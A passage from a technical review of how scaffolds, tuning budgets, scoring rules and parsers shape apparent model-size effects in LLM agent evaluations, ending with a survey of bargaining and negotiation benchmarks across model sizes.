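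Gundlach and colleagues report that scaffold choice explained more of the variation in the leaderboard's scores than model choice did. Their analysis first accounts for the benchmark and the cost of each run, which together explain about 52 percent of the variation. Stronger models often cost more, so accounting for cost may already remove part of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark. The analysis is good evidence that scaffolds can change model rankings, but it does not show that scaffolds matter more than model size.

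### Why the results differ

**Task difficulty and score limits** can make the same scaffold narrow the gap between a small and a large model on one set of tasks and widen it on another. Suppose a scaffold multiplies every model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.67. These invented figures show the effect on both models for two sets of tasks.

| | Small model | Large model | Gap |
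|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, without scaffold | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Easy tasks, with scaffold | 80% | 96% | 16 points |
| Hard tasks, without scaffold | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Hard tasks, with scaffold | 12% | 80% | 68 points |

The large model has little left to gain on the easy tasks because it already scores close to the maximum. On the hard tasks, the small model scores so close to zero that even a large proportional improvement adds few points. This may partly explain why gaps narrowed in econometric coding but Opus gained so much on the harder GAIA questions.

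Score limits do not fully explain why scaffolds affect models differently. Starace also measured the effects on the odds scale, and Opus still gained more than most of the other models. Score limits also cannot explain why a scaffold makes some models worse.

**Some scaffolds need a capable model.** *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a harness that has the model review each step before taking it. Compared with an alternative harness, this raised accuracy by 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered it by 1 point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A weak model may reject good steps or approve bad ones. By contrast, the repeat-blocking rule in the comparison of five harnesses required no judgement from the model, which may be why it helped the smallest model so much.

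**Scaffolds often suit the model they were built for.** Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one web-browsing scaffold and OpenAI models in another. Developers can also train a model inside their own scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may explain the exceptional results of Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code, although their data cannot confirm it.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that developers' own coding scores consistently exceed the best open-source results. For GPT-5 variants, the developer's score was 80.0 percent and the best open-source result was 72.8 percent, although model versions and settings also differed. If an evaluator tests models of every size with the flagship's own harness, the flagship may have an advantage unrelated to its size.

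A scaffold built for a small model can produce the opposite bias. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), an automatically built scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.488 to 0.763, and the scaffolded model beat the larger GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had no scaffold, so the result does not show which model would do better with equal elicitation.

### An equal and declared elicitation budget

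Unequal tuning can create a false size effect through luck alone. Suppose an evaluator tries eight equally good settings, and the score for each has a standard error of 3 points. The best score will on average be about 4 points too high. With only two settings, it will be less than 2 points too high. A large model tuned eight times would then have an average advantage of about 2.6 points over a small model tuned twice, even if tuning helped neither. Scoring the chosen settings on new games removes this advantage, but the model with more attempts may still have better settings.

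The following procedure gives a 4B and a 32B model playing Alice the same budget and keeps the tuning separate from the result. The numbers are examples.

1. **Separate the games.** Use 100 combinations of product and reservation price for tuning and 400 others for the final result. Nobody should run the final games until the settings are fixed.
2. **Set two budgets.** *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) separates the money for comparing agents from the limit on what the chosen agent may cost to run. Here, each model gets 800 tuning games and the same maximum computation per negotiation.
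3. **Give each model the same search.** Try the same eight settings on the 100 tuning games, including reasoning on and off, two token limits, and versions with and without notes or planning. If people adjust prompts by hand, give each model the same number of hours. Count abandoned attempts too. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) counts runs from both the search for a scaffold and the final choice.
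4. **Fix the selection rule in advance.** For example, choose the setting with the highest average surplus within the computation limit, with failed negotiations counted as zero.
5. **Run the final games under both rules.** Every model plays once with common settings and once with its own best settings. Then calculate the size-by-design interaction. If the budget allows, also give each model the settings chosen for the other, to see whether they suit only one size.
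6. **Publish the search.** Report every setting tried, its tuning score, the hours and computation spent, and the final results with deal rates. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a log of this kind with a final test on held-out data, which helps readers tell a robust improvement from one that only fits the tuning sample.

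## From outcomes to a size trend

After the games, an evaluator has a log of each model's offers, errors and payoffs, and must convert each log into a score to plot against model size. The same logs can produce a steep curve, a flat one or a sudden jump, depending on the scoring method.

### Small error rates over many turns

Suppose a simulated business runs for 50 turns, and a small, a medium and a large model handle each turn correctly with probability 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 respectively. If errors are independent, each model's chance of a faultless run is its per-turn probability raised to the 50th power.

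| Per-turn reliability | 1 turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 500 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The large model leads the small one by 4 percentage points on a single turn and by 53 points over 50 turns. Over 500 turns, all three models almost always make at least one mistake, so the lead disappears. The evaluator's choice of run length therefore affects, perhaps unintentionally, how much model size seems to matter.

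The differences between the models look much less dramatic when we count errors. Over 50 turns, the models make 2.5, 1 and 0.5 errors on average. Which score is better depends on what an error costs. The owner cares about faultless runs if one wrong order can bankrupt the firm, but if it costs a day's sales, the number of errors is closer to the owner's loss.

### The argument over sudden jumps

In the early 2020s, researchers reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of score had produced most of the jumps. Even if a model's chance p of getting one token right rises smoothly with size, its score on a task that requires L correct tokens in a row is roughly p^L, which stays near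 zero and then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains with model size come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When only an exactly correct answer counted, accuracy on longer answers jumped with size. When the score was the number of wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. Adding test questions showed that even the small models performed above chance, but their correct answers were too rare for a short test to detect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed jumps came from two all-or-nothing scores.

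A pass mark can make the success rate jump even without compounding. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows this with a score that grows steadily with the logarithm of size. In an invented business example, three models end the year with average balances of $400, $900 and $1,400, and each model's runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200. If success means finishing above $1,000, the success rates are about 0, 31 and 98 percent, although the average balance rises by $500 each time.

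Later work found jumps that persist when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and performance still began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained from different random starting points fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers, even with a continuous score. A jump between two released models could therefore be partly due to chance in training.

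An economic study should report the payoff alongside any pass rate. A jump in the pass rate alone is probably due to the pass mark. If the payoff jumps too, the evaluator still has to rule out other differences between the models before attributing the jump to size.

### Larger models in longer runs

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used compounding to argue that small gains in reliability can be worth a lot. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the longest run that a model completes with probability s is

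H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At the three reliabilities above, a model has a 50 percent chance of completing runs of about 14, 34 and 69 steps respectively. Raising reliability from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the length. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never recovers from a mistake.

In the experiment, each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn contained one word, and the model had to look up its number and report the new running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. It resembles the bookkeeping in a simulated firm, where a model has to keep its cash balance correct from day to day.

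All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, except the two 4B models, were almost perfect on the first turn. The larger models in both families kept the total right for many more turns, and a one-turn test would have missed most of this advantage. Because the pattern appears in both families, it is less likely to be due to a quirk of one developer's training.

Even so, fewer than half of the 32B Qwen3 model's runs were still faultless by turn 15. With a constant reliability of 0.99 per turn, half would have been faultless until about turn 69, so the error rate must have risen. Sinha and colleagues traced part of the rise to the models' own mistakes by inserting wrong totals into the history, which lowered accuracy at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate with a long, correct history, but size did not prevent the loss of accuracy caused by a history full of errors. Earlier errors did not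 affect Qwen3 models with reasoning on, and size still helped these models on a harder version with ten words per turn.

Format errors were not the main cause. They occurred in about 10 percent of cases, more often in small models. The exception was the 8B Qwen3 model, which had a higher rate because it wrote its working in the answer field. If errors were independent across turns, a 10 percent rate could still affect most runs, since only 21 percent (0.9^15) would get through 15 turns without one, but the effect would be small if the same few runs kept failing. A separate test provides better evidence that format errors were not the main cause. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding them, but gradually lost accuracy when they had to keep a running total.

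### Easy and hard tasks

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen et al., 2026) measured how the gap in success rate between smaller and larger agents changes with task difficulty. The study ran Qwen3 agents of 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters on 753 web-search and coding tasks, using the time human experts needed as the measure of difficulty. The table gives success rates for tasks that took experts up to 6 seconds and for those that took 12.5 to 60 minutes.

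| | Easiest: 4B | Easiest: 32B | Hardest: 4B | Hardest: 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 76% | 88% | 3% | 13% |
| Coding | 88% | 95% | 4% | 23% |

On the easiest tasks, the 4B agent's success rate was 87 percent of the 32B agent's in search and 92 percent in coding. On the hardest tasks, those ratios fell to 25 and 17 percent. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that small agents can nearly match large ones on simple work but fall far behind on complex work.

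The coding results support this on both measures. The gap between the two agents grew from 7.5 to 19 points, and the ratio between their odds of success grew from 2.7 to 7.5. The search results are less clear, because the odds ratio doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 but the gap shrank slightly, from 11 to 9 points. The hardest search group also has only 32 tasks, of which the 32B agent solved four and the 4B agent one. With a single run per task, chance could easily account for a difference of three tasks.

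In a bargaining study, the average gap between larger and smaller models therefore depends partly on the mix of easy and hard games. Alice's game is easy when Bob would pay far more than $8,000 and hard when he would pay barely more. An evaluator should define such groups before seeing any results and report the gap for each, both in points and as a ratio.

### Averages that leave out failed deals

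An average over only completed deals can mislead, as with PieArena's published scores, because it can favour a model that closes only the easiest ones. In the invented example below, two models try to sell Alice's product to four buyers. If a sale falls through, she gets $8,000 from John, which counts as no gain.

| Most the buyer would pay | Price from the 4B model | Price from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|
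| $8,600 | No deal | $8,300 |
| $9,000 | No deal | $8,500 |
| $10,000 | $9,800 | $9,000 |
| $12,000 | $9,800 | $10,000 |
| **Average price, completed deals** | **$9,800** | **$8,950** |
| **Average gain, all four buyers** | **$900** | **$950** |

The 4B model's average price is $850 higher, but it earns Alice $50 less per buyer. It never goes below $9,800, so its average leaves out the two buyers who would have lowered it.

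*TERMS-Bench* avoids this problem by splitting overall surplus into two factors, the deal rate and the share of surplus won in completed deals. In completed deals, GPT-4o-mini got 0.363 of the surplus, more than the 0.307 won by a simple program that gives up 10 percent of its remaining room with each offer. But the model closed only 52 percent of the feasible deals, while the program closed 94.5 percent, so the model got less over all feasible games (0.189, compared with 0.290).

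The effect of leaving out failed negotiations depends on how many fail and whether the failures differ by model size. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) leaves them out of its surplus shares. The deal rate was 96.8 percent for the lowest capability tier and 100 percent for the flagships, so the omission could have changed the averages only slightly. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where models run an online shop for a simulated year, the bargaining score excludes the 10.9 percent of negotiations that a model opened and never returned to. That is enough to affect a ranking if some models abandon far more negotiations than others.

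The main score should therefore cover every game in which a profitable deal was possible, with failures counted as zero. The deal rate and the share in completed deals can appear alongside it to explain the result. Games with no possible profitable deal need a separate score, because walking away is the right choice there.

### The same models with two parsers

Rejected replies can distort a size trend in the same way as failed deals. In the next example, also invented, Alice makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and earns nothing if the harness cannot read it. Her overall surplus share is therefore the valid-action rate multiplied by her share when the offer is valid. A strict parser (the part of the harness that reads replies) accepts only correctly formatted JSON, while a tolerant one also accepts a clear price in an ordinary sentence.

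| | 4B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus share when the offer is valid | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Valid-action rate, strict parser | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| **Overall share, strict parser** | **0.200** | **0.336** | **0.399** |
| Valid-action rate, tolerant parser | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **Overall share, tolerant parser** | **0.380** | **0.412** | **0.416** |

The gain from 4B to 32B is 0.199 with the strict parser and 0.036 with the tolerant one, so 82 percent of the strict parser's gain came from the interface. With a parser that could read every offer, the gain would be 0.02. In this example, bargaining ability stops improving at 14B, but the strict parser's curve keeps rising.

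The strict rates, which may look extreme, are about what per-turn rates of 89, 96 and 99 percent would produce if compounded over six moves.

An evaluator can run both parsers over saved replies to see which moves each would accept. In a game of several turns, whether a move is accepted affects later turns, so the evaluator has to replay the games with the second parser to find the final payoffs.

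A tolerant parser can also misread replies. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a parser for a game with two actions, A and B. If a reply contains more than a single letter, the parser takes the first A or B that stands alone, so "A cautious player would pick B" would count as A. If it finds neither letter, it enters B as the move and records an error. The main analysis excludes every pair of players with a recorded error, which removes these default moves but also favours models that reply in the expected format. Such a parser may misread longer replies more often, so its readings need the same spot checks as a judge model's.

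### Separating size from design

The two-parser example contains an effect of size, an effect of the parser, and an effect of size that depends on the parser. Analysts can separate them by writing each score as a sum:

score = mean + size + design + size-by-design + error

- **Mean** is the average over all sizes and designs, 0.357 in the example.
- **Size** is the difference between a model's average over both parsers and the mean. It is −0.067 for 4B, +0.017 for 14B and +0.050 for 32B.
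- **Design** is the difference between a parser's average over all models and the mean, −0.045 for the strict parser and +0.045 for the tolerant one.
- **Size-by-design** is whatever the first three terms leave unexplained in the average for one model with one parser. With the strict parser, it is −0.045 for 4B and +0.037 for 32B.
- **Error** is the difference between a single run and the average for the same model and parser. The example has no chance variation, so it is zero.

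For the 4B model with the strict parser, the sum is 0.357 − 0.067 − 0.045 − 0.045 = 0.200.

The size terms for 4B and 32B differ by 0.117. This is the average of the gaps under the two parsers, 0.199 and 0.036, and is not close to either one. When the size-by-design term is large, the gap for each design is more useful than one overall size effect.

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) applied the same sum to medical tasks, with "model" in place of "size" because their five models come from different developers. They ran every model in each of five harnesses, three times on each of 107 tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on questions they all answered, much as the two parsers did.

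The sum is reliable only if models and designs overlap. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents, many of which used a model that appeared in only one scaffold. Across all runs, models accounted for 53 percent of the variation in ability and scaffolds for 38 percent, but the method's starting assumptions largely determined that split. Among models and scaffolds that each appeared in at least two combinations, models accounted for 81 percent and scaffolds for 14 percent. An evaluator should therefore run every model with every design, even if that means testing fewer designs.

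A design choice can have a small average effect because larger effects in opposite directions cancel out. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained about 0.5 percent of the variation in safety scores, while its interaction with the choice of benchmark explained about three times as much. Such percentages also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. Liang and Xu attribute about 66 percent of the explained variation in bargaining efficiency to capability. That share would probably have been much lower if the study had included only flagship models.

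The error term can be large. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267. But rerunning another model with identical settings raised its score from 0.733 to 0.867, so chance alone produced a difference about half as large.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that noise from test items, prompt wordings and repeated runs shrinks as an evaluator adds more of each within one design, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, shrinks only when the evaluator averages over several designs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that model rankings on agent leaderboards look more reliable than they are when analysts credit the model alone for what it achieves with its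 scaffold.

### Fitting a slope

To summarise a whole ladder, an analyst can fit a line to the scores. Size should enter as a logarithm, because going from 4B to 8B is a much bigger change than going from 28B to 32B. Let x be the number of doublings above 4B, which is 0 for 4B, 1.8 for 14B and 3 for 32B. Let D be 0 for the strict parser and 1 for the tolerant one. The line is

Y = a + bx + cD + dxD

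Here b is the gain per doubling with the strict parser, c is the parser's effect at 4B, and d is the change in the gain per doubling with the tolerant parser. In the example, b = 0.067 and d = −0.055, so each doubling adds 6.7 points of surplus share with the strict parser and 1.2 with the tolerant one.

**Whole games are the unit of analysis.** *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that the turns of one conversation depend on each other, so pooled turns contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a model plays 100 games of ten turns, and the scores of any two turns in the same game have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 turns contain about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182 independent turns. An analyst who treats all 1,000 as independent will report a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. For the same reason, a simulated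 year of running a business counts as one observation, not as 365 daily ones.

If every model plays the same games, as in TERMS-Bench, the analyst can compare their scores game by game, so no model scores higher or lower because it happened to face more generous or stubborn opponents. To estimate uncertainty, the analyst can repeatedly draw games at random, keeping all the models' results for each game together, and recalculate the slope each time.

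Ten thousand games per model can show precisely how three models differ, but the trend line is still fitted to only three sizes. If the analyst wants to generalise to other models and treats each model's distance from the line as random, the 95 percent interval for the slope extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimate with three sizes, 4.3 with four, and 2.4 with eight.

The shape of the trend is even harder to determine. A straight line fits the strict parser's three scores well, but a curve that gradually levels off fits them exactly. At 128B, the line predicts a surplus share of 0.54 and the curve predicts 0.47. If bargaining ability stays at its 14B level, the score cannot exceed 0.42, so both predictions would be too high.

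Having four model sizes leaves similar doubts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. A common index of sudden jumps does not flag this series, although the rise from 20 to 90 percent looks like one. Testing a model between the last two sizes might show whether the rise was gradual. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law to their results because they had at most four sizes from any model family. With so few sizes, it is safer to report the differences in score between neighbouring models and not to predict how models larger than those tested would score.

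### Which patterns support a size effect

Before seeing any results, the evaluator should choose the smallest gap that would matter, for example 3 points of surplus share, and at least two reasonable test designs for the same game. The evaluator should then estimate the gap between the smallest and largest model under each design, with a 95 percent interval.

Testing whether the size effect differs between designs requires comparing the effects directly. Suppose the larger model leads by 8 points (plus or minus 6) with one parser and by 5 points (plus or minus 6) with another. The two leads differ by 3 points, and if the estimates are independent, the interval for that difference is plus or minus 8.5. The data therefore do not show that the size effect depends on the parser, even though only the first lead's interval excludes zero.

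| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The larger model leads by at least 3 points with every design, every interval excludes zero, and failed games count as zero | A size effect within this family and range; a second family with the same pattern makes differences in training a less likely cause |
| The larger model leads with every design, but by clearly different amounts | A size effect that depends on the design; report each gap |
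| The larger model leads clearly with one design, but the whole interval lies within 3 points of zero once the interface accepts more replies | A design effect |
| The larger model clearly leads with one design and clearly trails with another | A design effect on the direction of the trend; no general size effect |
| All models gain or lose about the same when the design changes, and every interval for the gap lies within 3 points of zero | A design effect on the level of the scores; no size effect large enough to matter |
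| The intervals include both zero and gaps of more than 3 points | Neither; run more games or more designs |
| Scores sit at a floor or ceiling, or one out-of-family model creates the trend | Neither; change the task or the ladder |

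## Bargaining and negotiation

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest published evidence that larger models negotiate better deals. Six models from one family negotiated prices, and the larger ones did better as both buyers and sellers. Other bargaining studies find smaller gains, no gains, or gains that depend on the opponent.

### Six Qwen models buying and selling

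In this study, a buyer and a seller negotiate in ordinary language over a real product, such as a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995. Both know the retail price, but only the seller knows the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o estimated at $21,596 for the Camry, and only the buyer knows its budget. The buyer speaks first, and the two have up to 30 rounds to agree.

The main measure is the price reduction rate:

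price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) / retail price

If the Camry sells for $25,000, the rate is 7.4 percent. A buyer wants a high rate and a seller wants a low one.

For the size comparison, Zhu and colleagues used six Qwen2.5 instruct models, from 0.5B to 32B parameters. The six first played one another as both buyers and sellers, and then each played DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study. Larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, both against one another and against DeepSeek-R1.

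A separate comparison gives exact figures for two of these sizes. It covers 39 negotiations that all seven model pairings completed.

| Price reduction rate | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Selling to DeepSeek-R1 | 13.1% | 11.3% | 6.1% |

On a $30,000 car, moving from a 7B to a 14B model would save the buyer about $580 or earn the seller about $550 more. These are useful amounts, but the estimates come from a small sample that excludes every negotiation in which any of the pairings failed.

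The study's main strength is that its models come from one generation, but it is limited mainly by its use of one prompt for each role. Zhu and colleagues avoided extensive prompt tuning and acknowledge that behaviour is highly sensitive to the prompt. Their results therefore cannot show whether the size gain would shrink or grow with different wording.

The models write free text, so a small model cannot lose a sale through a broken tool call. However, errors in interpreting that text could affect the results. GPT-4o reads each seller's message for a price and judges from the buyer's reply whether the buyer is accepting, rejecting or continuing. The study does not report how often GPT-4o misread models of each size.

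Zhu and colleagues also report no valid-action rate. They count a negotiation that reaches round 30 as a rejection. They separately count deals that broke a stated limit, but only for the nine models in the main comparison, which include only two of the six Qwen sizes. The 7B model bought over budget in 11.8 percent of negotiations and sold below cost in 7.9 percent. For the 14B model, the figures were 4.8 and 2.1 percent.

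Deals that break a price limit affect the price measure. In one of the five budget settings, the buyer's budget was 20 percent below the seller's cost, so any deal broke at least one side's limit and the right move was to walk away. A small model that sold anyway would record a large discount and appear to be bad at bargaining, when its mistake was to ignore an instruction. Both bad bargaining and ignored instructions lose money for the product's owner, but a simple check on the final price would block the deals that break the seller's limit, without the need for a larger model.

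A model can get good prices on average and still lose sales. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles but closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 earned the largest total profit.

Across all the model families in the study, size predicted negotiation performance much less well. The correlation between parameter count and an overall negotiation score was 0.53, compared with 0.93 for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Zhu and colleagues partly attribute the weak correlation to GPT-3.5, an old model that they treat as large, and to GPT-4o-mini, whose size they had to estimate. Both problems are typical of size comparisons that mix model families.

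### Sellers mattered more than buyers

The average price reduction varied more with the choice of seller than with the choice of buyer. It differed by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers facing a GPT-3.5 buyer, but by at most 2.6 points across buyers facing a GPT-3.5 seller. Among the models that negotiated with DeepSeek-R1, the range was 11.2 points for sellers and 3.1 for buyers.

A likely reason is that the seller starts from a posted price and is the only side that knows the cost. A seller that refuses to lower its price keeps it near retail whatever the buyer says, whereas a weak seller can give away most of its margin. The asymmetry varies across pairs of models, and between the 7B and 14B Qwen models the gains in the two roles were almost identical.

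A model's rank can also depend on its role. In the freight tournament, Llama 3.3 70B was competitive with the best engines as a shipper but not as a carrier. Evaluators should therefore report the size effect separately for each role. A study that tests only buyers may find little effect because buyers have little influence on the price.

### A benchmark with no consistent size gain

AgoraBench, from Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, does test only buyers. Its nine settings range from a plain camera sale to markets with a single seller, payment by instalments or several products to choose from. The MERIT score combines three quantities:

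MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

- **CS** is the buyer's surplus share, or (most the buyer would pay − price) / (most the buyer would pay − seller's cost).
- **NP** is how far the buyer moved the seller, or (asking price − price) / (asking price − seller's cost).
- **AR** is the similarity between the product bought and the product wanted, measured by comparing numerical representations of their descriptions.

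The researchers chose the weights to match the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. Suppose the seller's cost is $400, the asking price is $550 and the buyer would pay at most $500. Buying the right product for $450 scores about 2.2 out of 3. Paying $500 still scores 1.4, so the score rewards closing a deal even on poor terms.

The table shows averages over the nine settings.

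| Buyer | MERIT score | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.26 | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.24 | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.25 | 83.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.04 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.38 | 80.3% |

The three GPT models scored almost the same, but Gemini Pro was well ahead of Flash. The results suggest that failed negotiations count as zero. If so, about half of the Gemini gap comes from closing more deals and half from getting better deals. OpenAI and Google do not publish these models' sizes, so the comparison is between capability tiers.

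Oh and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models of known size, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, against a DeepSeek seller, using three methods. In ReAct, the model writes a thought before each message. In OG-Narrator, a program raises the buyer's offer on a fixed schedule from 50 to 100 percent of the budget, and the model supplies the words. MERIT feedback guides the model to estimate the seller's cost and calculate the parts of the score for possible prices.

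| Method | One product: 20B | One product: 120B | Several products: 20B | Several products: 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.33 | 1.32 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| OG-Narrator | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| MERIT feedback | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.43 |

With one product, the larger model had no advantage under any method. With several products, its score was 0.28 higher under ReAct but only 0.02 higher with MERIT feedback, a size-by-design interaction of 0.26. Under ReAct, the larger model reached a deal in 86 percent of these negotiations, compared with 65 percent for the smaller one. Dividing each score by the deal rate gives about 1.5 for both models, so the larger model scored higher because it reached deals more often.

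MERIT feedback shows the model how the benchmark will grade it, so part of the improvement may be specific to this score. The two models are also closer in size than their names suggest, because both are mixture-of-experts models and they have about 3.6B and 5.1B active parameters. These results are therefore weak evidence about dense models of 20B and 120B.

Changing the method could reverse a ranking. Against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller with several products, GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o by 0.45 under ReAct but trailed it by 0.04 with MERIT feedback. The gap between model tiers also depended on who made the first offer. In the camera market, Gemini Pro paid $37 less than Flash when the seller opened at $550, and $63 less when the buyer opened.

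AgoraBench shows that a single prompt is a weak basis for a general claim about size. It does not refute the Qwen2.5 result, however, because it uses different models, a different score and only one role.

### How patience was set in the supply-chain study

Liang and Xu examined how a model's tier, its provider and the cost of delay affect bargaining. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds. Nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, played copies of themselves in 2,160 baseline negotiations.

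Liang and Xu set each agent's patience with a discount factor, δ, in the prompt. A profit agreed in round t is multiplied by δ to the power t − 1, so a $1,000 profit agreed in round 3 counts as $810 for an agent with a δ of 0.9 and $160 for one with a δ of 0.4. They used four combinations: both agents at 0.9, the buyer at 0.7 or 0.4 with the seller at 0.9, and the seller at 0.4 with the buyer at 0.9. Both agents knew both values.

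In theory, the less patient side should accept worse terms to avoid delay. If demand were known and the buyer made the first offer, the buyer's share of the surplus would be

buyer's share = (1 − δ of seller) / (1 − δ of buyer × δ of seller)

This is 94 percent with the buyer at 0.9 and the seller at 0.4, and 16 percent with the values reversed. The study's main benchmark, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, also accounts for the hidden demand. In this equilibrium, each side follows its best plan given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the offers it sees.

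In the benchmark, the buyer gets about 91 percent when it is the patient side and 13 percent when it is the impatient one. The models' buyers got 71 and 40 percent. Their share was larger when they were the patient side, as in the benchmark, but stayed much closer to an even split. The models also took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark.

Follow-up games between different models allow a rough comparison of the three influences.

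| Change | Effect on the buyer's share |
|---|---|
| Swap the roles of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 17 points |
| Swap the roles of two providers' flagships | 7 to 18 points |
| Reverse which side is patient, in games between flagships | 35 points |

Patience had the largest effect, but it is part of the game's payoffs, not a trait of the model. A wider range of patience values (δ) would probably have produced a larger effect. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share, but their design explained only 15 percent of the total variation. Patience therefore accounts for about 14 percent of the total variation, and model tier for about 1 percent.

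A shared patience setting may also suit some tiers better than others. When each round of delay reduced the buyer's payoff by 10 percent, GPT-5.2 earned most on average with the true value, 0.9, in its prompt. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini earned more as buyers when the prompt gave 0.7. Each of these settings was the best of three compared on the same data, so the gains might be smaller in a new test.

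### Why the advantage depends on the opponent

The games between GPT-5.2, the flagship, and GPT-5-mini, the middle tier, show how much a better model helps in each role. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Upgrading the buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 adds 2.7 points against the stronger seller and 10.4 against the weaker one. The same upgrade for the seller adds 14.4 points against the stronger buyer and 6.7 against the weaker one. The gain therefore depends on both the model's role and its opponent, although on average it is larger for sellers than for buyers.

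Games between copies of one model can be especially misleading about which model is the better buyer. GPT-5.2 gets a larger share than GPT-5-mini when buying from either model. But in self-play its buyer's share is lower, at 37.9 percent compared with 41.9 percent for GPT-5-mini, because it has to buy from GPT-5.2, the tougher seller.

Qwen3-Max is a more extreme case. Its buyers got 91 percent of the surplus in self-play, but about 60 percent against the OpenAI and Google flagships. When it sold to those flagships, it kept 27 percent. Its high self-play figure therefore reflects its weakness as a seller more than its strength as a buyer.

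The same problem affects Liang and Xu's conclusion that a more capable model does not necessarily get more for a buyer. Their evidence is that when they raised the retail price to $120, GPT-4o-mini buyers earned $2,782 per negotiation and GPT-5.2 buyers earned $2,059. But the GPT-4o-mini buyers were buying from GPT-4o-mini sellers, so their extra profit could have come from sellers that conceded too easily. Testing both buyers against the same sellers would show whether it did.

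Evaluators can avoid this problem by having models of each size play models of every other size in both roles, or by using several fixed opponents. Using one fixed opponent makes the comparison fair, but the size effect may be specific to that opponent.

### Three sizes of Qwen3

Liang and Xu's closest approach to a model-size ladder uses Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Max, with 240 self-play negotiations each.

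| | 14B | 32B | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 63.1% | 66.8% | 91.4% |
| Share of the possible surplus created | 94.1% | 96.1% | 98.7% |
| The same, with delay discounted | 51.6% | 62.6% | 50.8% |
| Deals that lost money for one side | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

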